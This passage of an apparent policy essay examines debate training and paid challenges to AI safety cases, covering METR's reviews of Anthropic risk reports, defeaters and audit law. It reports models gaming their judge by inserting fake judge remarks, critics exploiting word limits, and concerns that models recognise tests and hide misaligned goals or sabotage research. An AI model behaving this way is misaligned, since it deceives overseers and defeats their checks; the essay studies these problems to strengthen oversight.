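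For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model without a critic. Its accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

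With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest and is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Avoiding the decline matters more, because on a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

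The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

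Convincing the judge of the truth was harder for the critic than finding it. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about these experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why they accept a dishonest critic. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. That suits a developer who wants a better model, but a foundation that reads the debate to decide on a grant has no use for a critic that invents faults.

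### Where the results conflict

Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced judge hacking, but in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), hacking got worse during debate training as the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. The proposer's accuracy still rose, whereas it collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems when training began, so Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason before answering. Some of its later improvement may have only made up for that restriction. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they restrained the critic with a word limit. The word limit probably contributed a good deal to their success,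 since the critic took over in both experiments when it had the chance.

Findings on rebuttals also seem to conflict. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and Kenton and colleagues found the same with their standard judge. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy a lot, almost to the level the standard judge reached without rebuttals. A rebuttal may be worth paying for when the judge can't check the critic's claims herself, or when the critic has learned to bluff, as it did in the training runs.

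The proofs haven't yet led to reliable training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models with a version of prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts, using rewards designed to match the theory. The models consistently failed to become more truthful, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. The theory describes what happens when both sides play well, but training may never get them to play that well.

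Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained intensively against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A critic with a word limit prevented this on maths problems, where each answer was either right or wrong. A persuasive model has more room to mislead a judge about whether to fund a programme, because she can't calculate the answer and nobody has an answer key that would show when her verdicts had started to go wrong.

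## Paying for challenges to an AI safety case

A company or regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use has no answer key either. It may have to rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that an AI agent will not cause a catastrophe. It states the conditions under which the claim holds, perhaps that only the developer's own staff use the agent and that a monitor checks its work. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence, such as test results.

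The developer normally writes the safety case because it knows the system best. In AI, the developer usually also decides whether the case is good enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft regular risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems would pose similar risks anyway.

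The foundation in the earlier examples wanted to know if programme B's evidence was bad, because it would otherwise waste its own grant. An AI developer has less reason to want bad news. If a critic refutes its safety case, the developer may lose sales or fall behind its competitors. If the case is wrong and nobody notices, other people will bear most of the harm.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

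In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ had an independent role, according to the official inquiry into the accident, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took four years (Risktec, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*), and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees at more than £3m.

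Haddon-Cave found the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Paying them more for the same work probably wouldn't have helped, since they thought they already knew the answer.

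Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts first in its list of her criticisms. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not look very hard for evidence that it isn't. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read such a case fall into the same bias.

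Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection but reject the idea that engineers write the cases only at the end of development. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, disputed the criticism more strongly in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list. He asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it badly. His question is a fair objection to singling out safety cases, but it doesn't show that the bias is small.

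The defenders' point about timing is also weaker for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases for mostly justifying systems that developers have already built, whereas other industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. A developer that writes its case just before release has a lot to lose by finding a serious problem.

### Recording reasons for doubt

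A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step of a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method of writing safety cases that includes a systematic search for defeaters. Whoever writes the case must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the case doesn't support its main claim until every defeater has been refuted or accepted.

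This is a useful discipline, but a developer that wants approval can raise easy objections to its own case and refute them, or accept a serious one as a residual doubt and proceed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for every defeater, including dismissed ones, so that a reviewer can check whether each dismissal was justified. Such a record would also help settle disputes about who found a problem first.

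The following sample case, with invented numbers, shows how defeaters work. A developer wants its staff to use an AI agent for programming for one year. It puts the chance that the agent causes a catastrophe through sabotage at 1 in 10,000, because three premises would all have to fail:

| Premise | Evidence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't carry out serious sabotage | Tests on difficult tasks | 10% |
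| The agent wouldn't try | A simulated assignment with opportunities to do harm | 1% |
| The monitor would stop an attempt | It stopped 180 of 200 planted attempts | 10% |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, including *rebutting* and *undermining* defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a record of the agent attempting sabotage during ordinary work. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the possibility that the agent realised the assignment was a simulation.

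An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, so a case can be wrong even if all its test results are correct. The developer multiplied the three chances as if they were independent, but an agent capable of serious sabotage might also be harder to monitor. If the monitor would miss half of such an agent's attempts, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000.

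### Designing a paid challenge

Suppose a regulator will approve the agent only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000. Doubling any of the three percentages in the table would bring the risk up to that limit. The regulator's decision therefore depends most on whichever percentage is most likely to be badly wrong.

The evidence about the monitor is fairly strong. It missed 20 of 200 planted attempts, so its true miss rate is probably between 7% and 15% if those attempts resemble real ones. The evidence for the 1% chance that the agent would try to do harm is much weaker. The developer initially put that chance at 5% and believed that the simulation would expose a harmful agent 80% of the time. The agent behaved well, which lowered the estimate to about 1%. But if a harmful agent would have recognised the simulation 90% of the time and behaved well for that reason, the result lowers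 the estimate only to 4.6%. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 2,200, so the crux is the premise that the agent wouldn't try to do harm.

The regulator can use its limit to decide what counts as a confirmed defeater. The case fails if a harmful agent would recognise the simulation about a quarter of the time. A challenger could mix records of the simulation with records of real work and measure how well the agent tells them apart. An agent might recognise a test and behave no differently, so the terms need a rule for what follows from recognition. A cautious regulator could assume that a harmful agent would behave well whenever it recognised a test, unless the developer shows otherwise.

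Paying only for actual misbehaviour would be a mistake, because the failures that matter may be very rare. If the agent does something harmful once in 10,000 assignments, a challenger needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At $2 a run, that costs $60,000. A judge who insisted on seeing it happen again would have to spend about as much. A complete record of one failure should be enough, if the judge can check that nobody altered it. Showing that a test couldn't have detected a failure often costs less than finding the failure.

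The regulator should appoint a technical panel with no stake in the developer as the judge. The challenger needs the unredacted safety case, the raw test records, the version of the agent the staff will use, and permission to interview the people who ran the tests. Without that access, the challenger would mostly be criticising the developer's summary.

To see who should pay, suppose the agent's work is worth $20m a year and a catastrophe would cost $100bn. There is a 20% chance that the simulation is as weak as in the example, and a challenger would discover the weakness half the time. One challenge in ten would therefore stop a use of the agent that would have cost about $26m more than it was worth, so the average challenge is worth $2.6m to society. But the developer loses $20m whenever a challenge stops that use, or $2m per challenge on average. If the developer bears none of the harm,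 it is better off without the challenge, even if the challenge is free.

A developer therefore can't be the only buyer. Someone who represents the people at risk has to order the challenge, though they can make the developer pay for it through a fund. The challenger could get a fixed fee for completing an agreed set of checks and a bonus for each confirmed defeater that changes the decision.

Read strictly, Assurance 2.0 would require suspending the agent whenever a challenge is open, so anyone could stop a product by filing one. In this example, suspension is justified only if the challenge has more than about a one in four chance of being right. The panel could make a quick first estimate of that chance within a week and suspend the agent if it is above the threshold. The panel could also restrict the agent to work where sabotage would do little damage while it investigates the challenge.

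### What reviewers saw and changed

Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports began in earnest in 2025. The best documented are by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR takes donations but not funding from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free computing. Its reviewers get no bonus for finding a flaw, so their work is closer to unpaid criticism than to a bounty.

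In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, an outside organization, saw the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

One question was whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to leave out bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

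By the final version, METR's list of disagreements had fallen from 23 to 12. METR still thought the model might recognise tests without showing this in its reasoning, which would weaken the evidence of good behaviour. But it agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

The same doubt was more serious for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects that the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model very likely couldn't hide misaligned goals from the tests. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never said how often the model would have to misbehave to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without that threshold, a challenger can't know how much misbehavior they would need to show.

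Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report, and METR dropped eight of its objections. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence of safety, but the Nimrod also had a good record, and a few weeks of normal use is weak evidence about rare failures.

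Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out dangerous abilities had also become harder and more subjective. To show that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher within three months, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought it could. Five had originally given other answers, including two who said it was already possible, before Anthropic contacted them to clarify.

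A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk, but accepted the claim because of its own tests and months of public use.

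The reviewers refuted the argument without changing their view of the conclusion, so they would have earned nothing from a prize for changing the decision. But the next safety case might rest on a similar survey, and the outside evidence might be less reassuring. A buyer should therefore pay something for showing that a premise lacks adequate support, even if the decision stands.

By autumn 2026, reviewers had more access but couldn't share much of what they saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

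*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", and added in the private version that the speed-up might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader who saw only that statement would have underestimated how close the company was to a doubling.

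Developers also had considerable control over the reviews themselves. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports in early 2026. It could still veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that any of these companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment calls.

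A reviewer who takes no money can still depend on the developer for access. The published reviews may also look better than a random sample would, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has vetoed one.

Anthropic's current policy gives reviewers more freedom. They may publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. But the policy automatically requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models that have passed a high threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. Otherwise, it requires a review only if the oversight trust asks for one, and that review can be private. In a full review, the reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has usually approved the report, and the models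 may already be in use.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents (Wilson Sonsini), and publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

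A legal right of access solves one of METR's main problems, but the audit has a narrower scope. Latham & Watkins point out that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. A developer that promised to survey its staff and then did so could pass, even if the survey couldn't distinguish a 1% risk from a 40% one.

The law also forbids tying the auditor's payment to the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. This stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but it probably also rules out a bonus for confirmed defeaters. A bounty would need a separate contract with someone else. It is less clear whether the rule would allow a bonus for accuracy, like the one auditors received in Gujarat.

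Illinois developers will still choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The obvious alternative is a common fund, with a public body assigning the reviewers. If six developers each paid $2m a year, the fund could afford 12 challenges at $1m each. Donations can also keep reviewers financially independent of the companies, but donors may lose interest and can't compel a developer to hand over its records. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would remove the bigger conflict of interest, which is that developers judge their own arguments.

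### A safety case based on debate

Most safety cases so far have relied partly on the model's limited abilities. That argument will stop working as models improve, and developers will then have to show that a capable system won't use its abilities to do harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues outline how such a case might look for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research by producing false results.

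The developer would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it was in use. The case rests on four main claims: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest during use, and its work can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". To establish the first claim, the developer would have to show that training hadn't missed better strategies. The second claim requires debates in which honesty is the best strategy, even when the judge makes mistakes and the arguments are very complicated. Guan and Hou tried training models with a debate method, and it didn't make them more truthful, which is already a reason to doubt that training will meet both requirements.

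A paid challenger could test the second claim by looking for questions with known answers on which the agent wins debates dishonestly. Each one would be a confirmed failure. But finding none would be only modest evidence about questions that nobody can check, which are mainly what the developer wants the agent for.

The fourth claim may be the easiest to challenge. If the agent is honest on 99% of 10,000 tasks, it still produces 100 dishonest results. That may be tolerable if each is a small experiment that somebody will repeat, but not if one false result could persuade the company that its next model is safe. A challenger who finds a task where that could happen has a strong defeater, and can demonstrate it from a description of how the company works, without running the model.

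### Which payment schemes carry over

Argument prizes are poorly suited to challenging a safety case. They work best when the judge wants to know if she is wrong, and the developer's executives have a strong reason not to want to know. A public contest would also mostly attract people who had never seen the private evidence. A prize might still work for a general premise, such as the claim that debate makes models honest, because anyone can study that without the private evidence.

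Bounties suit a premise that a judge can test repeatedly, such as the claim that a monitor or safeguard works. They are much less useful for finding out whether a model has hidden bad intentions. An unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if competent people with enough access have tried to claim it.

The advocate design fits the problem best, because the developer is already an advocate for approval. The regulator can hire a challenger to argue against approval, with enough access to build a *counter-case*, an argument that the system isn't safe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 uses counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. The challenger's bonus should depend on confirmed defeaters. If it depended on the regulator refusing approval, the challenger would raise every objection that might frighten the panel. Employees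 may know of defeaters that no outsider would find, so the fund should also accept their reports and protect those who come forward, although it probably couldn't match the SEC's largest whistleblower awards.

Some defeaters will be too dangerous to publish, for instance if they explain how to bypass a safeguard against weapons development. A panel can examine these privately and publish only the premise affected, the severity and its ruling. METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). In its more recent work it also has the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A challenger should insist on that right before starting. Outsiders still can't check the ruling, but they will know when it relies on evidence they can't see.

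There may also be too few people to do the work. Reviewers need to understand how the newest models are trained, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR has to compete with the AI companies for staff. A contest in which most entrants earn nothing would waste qualified reviewers' scarce time, so a fund would do better to pay a few teams a salary and train more people.

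AI systems could help with the first search. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested language models on two safety cases and found that they could suggest known and new defeaters. Models are far more capable now, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. But a review by Claude would be a poor way to find a flaw in Claude that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended using several different models for important checks and having people verify the results.
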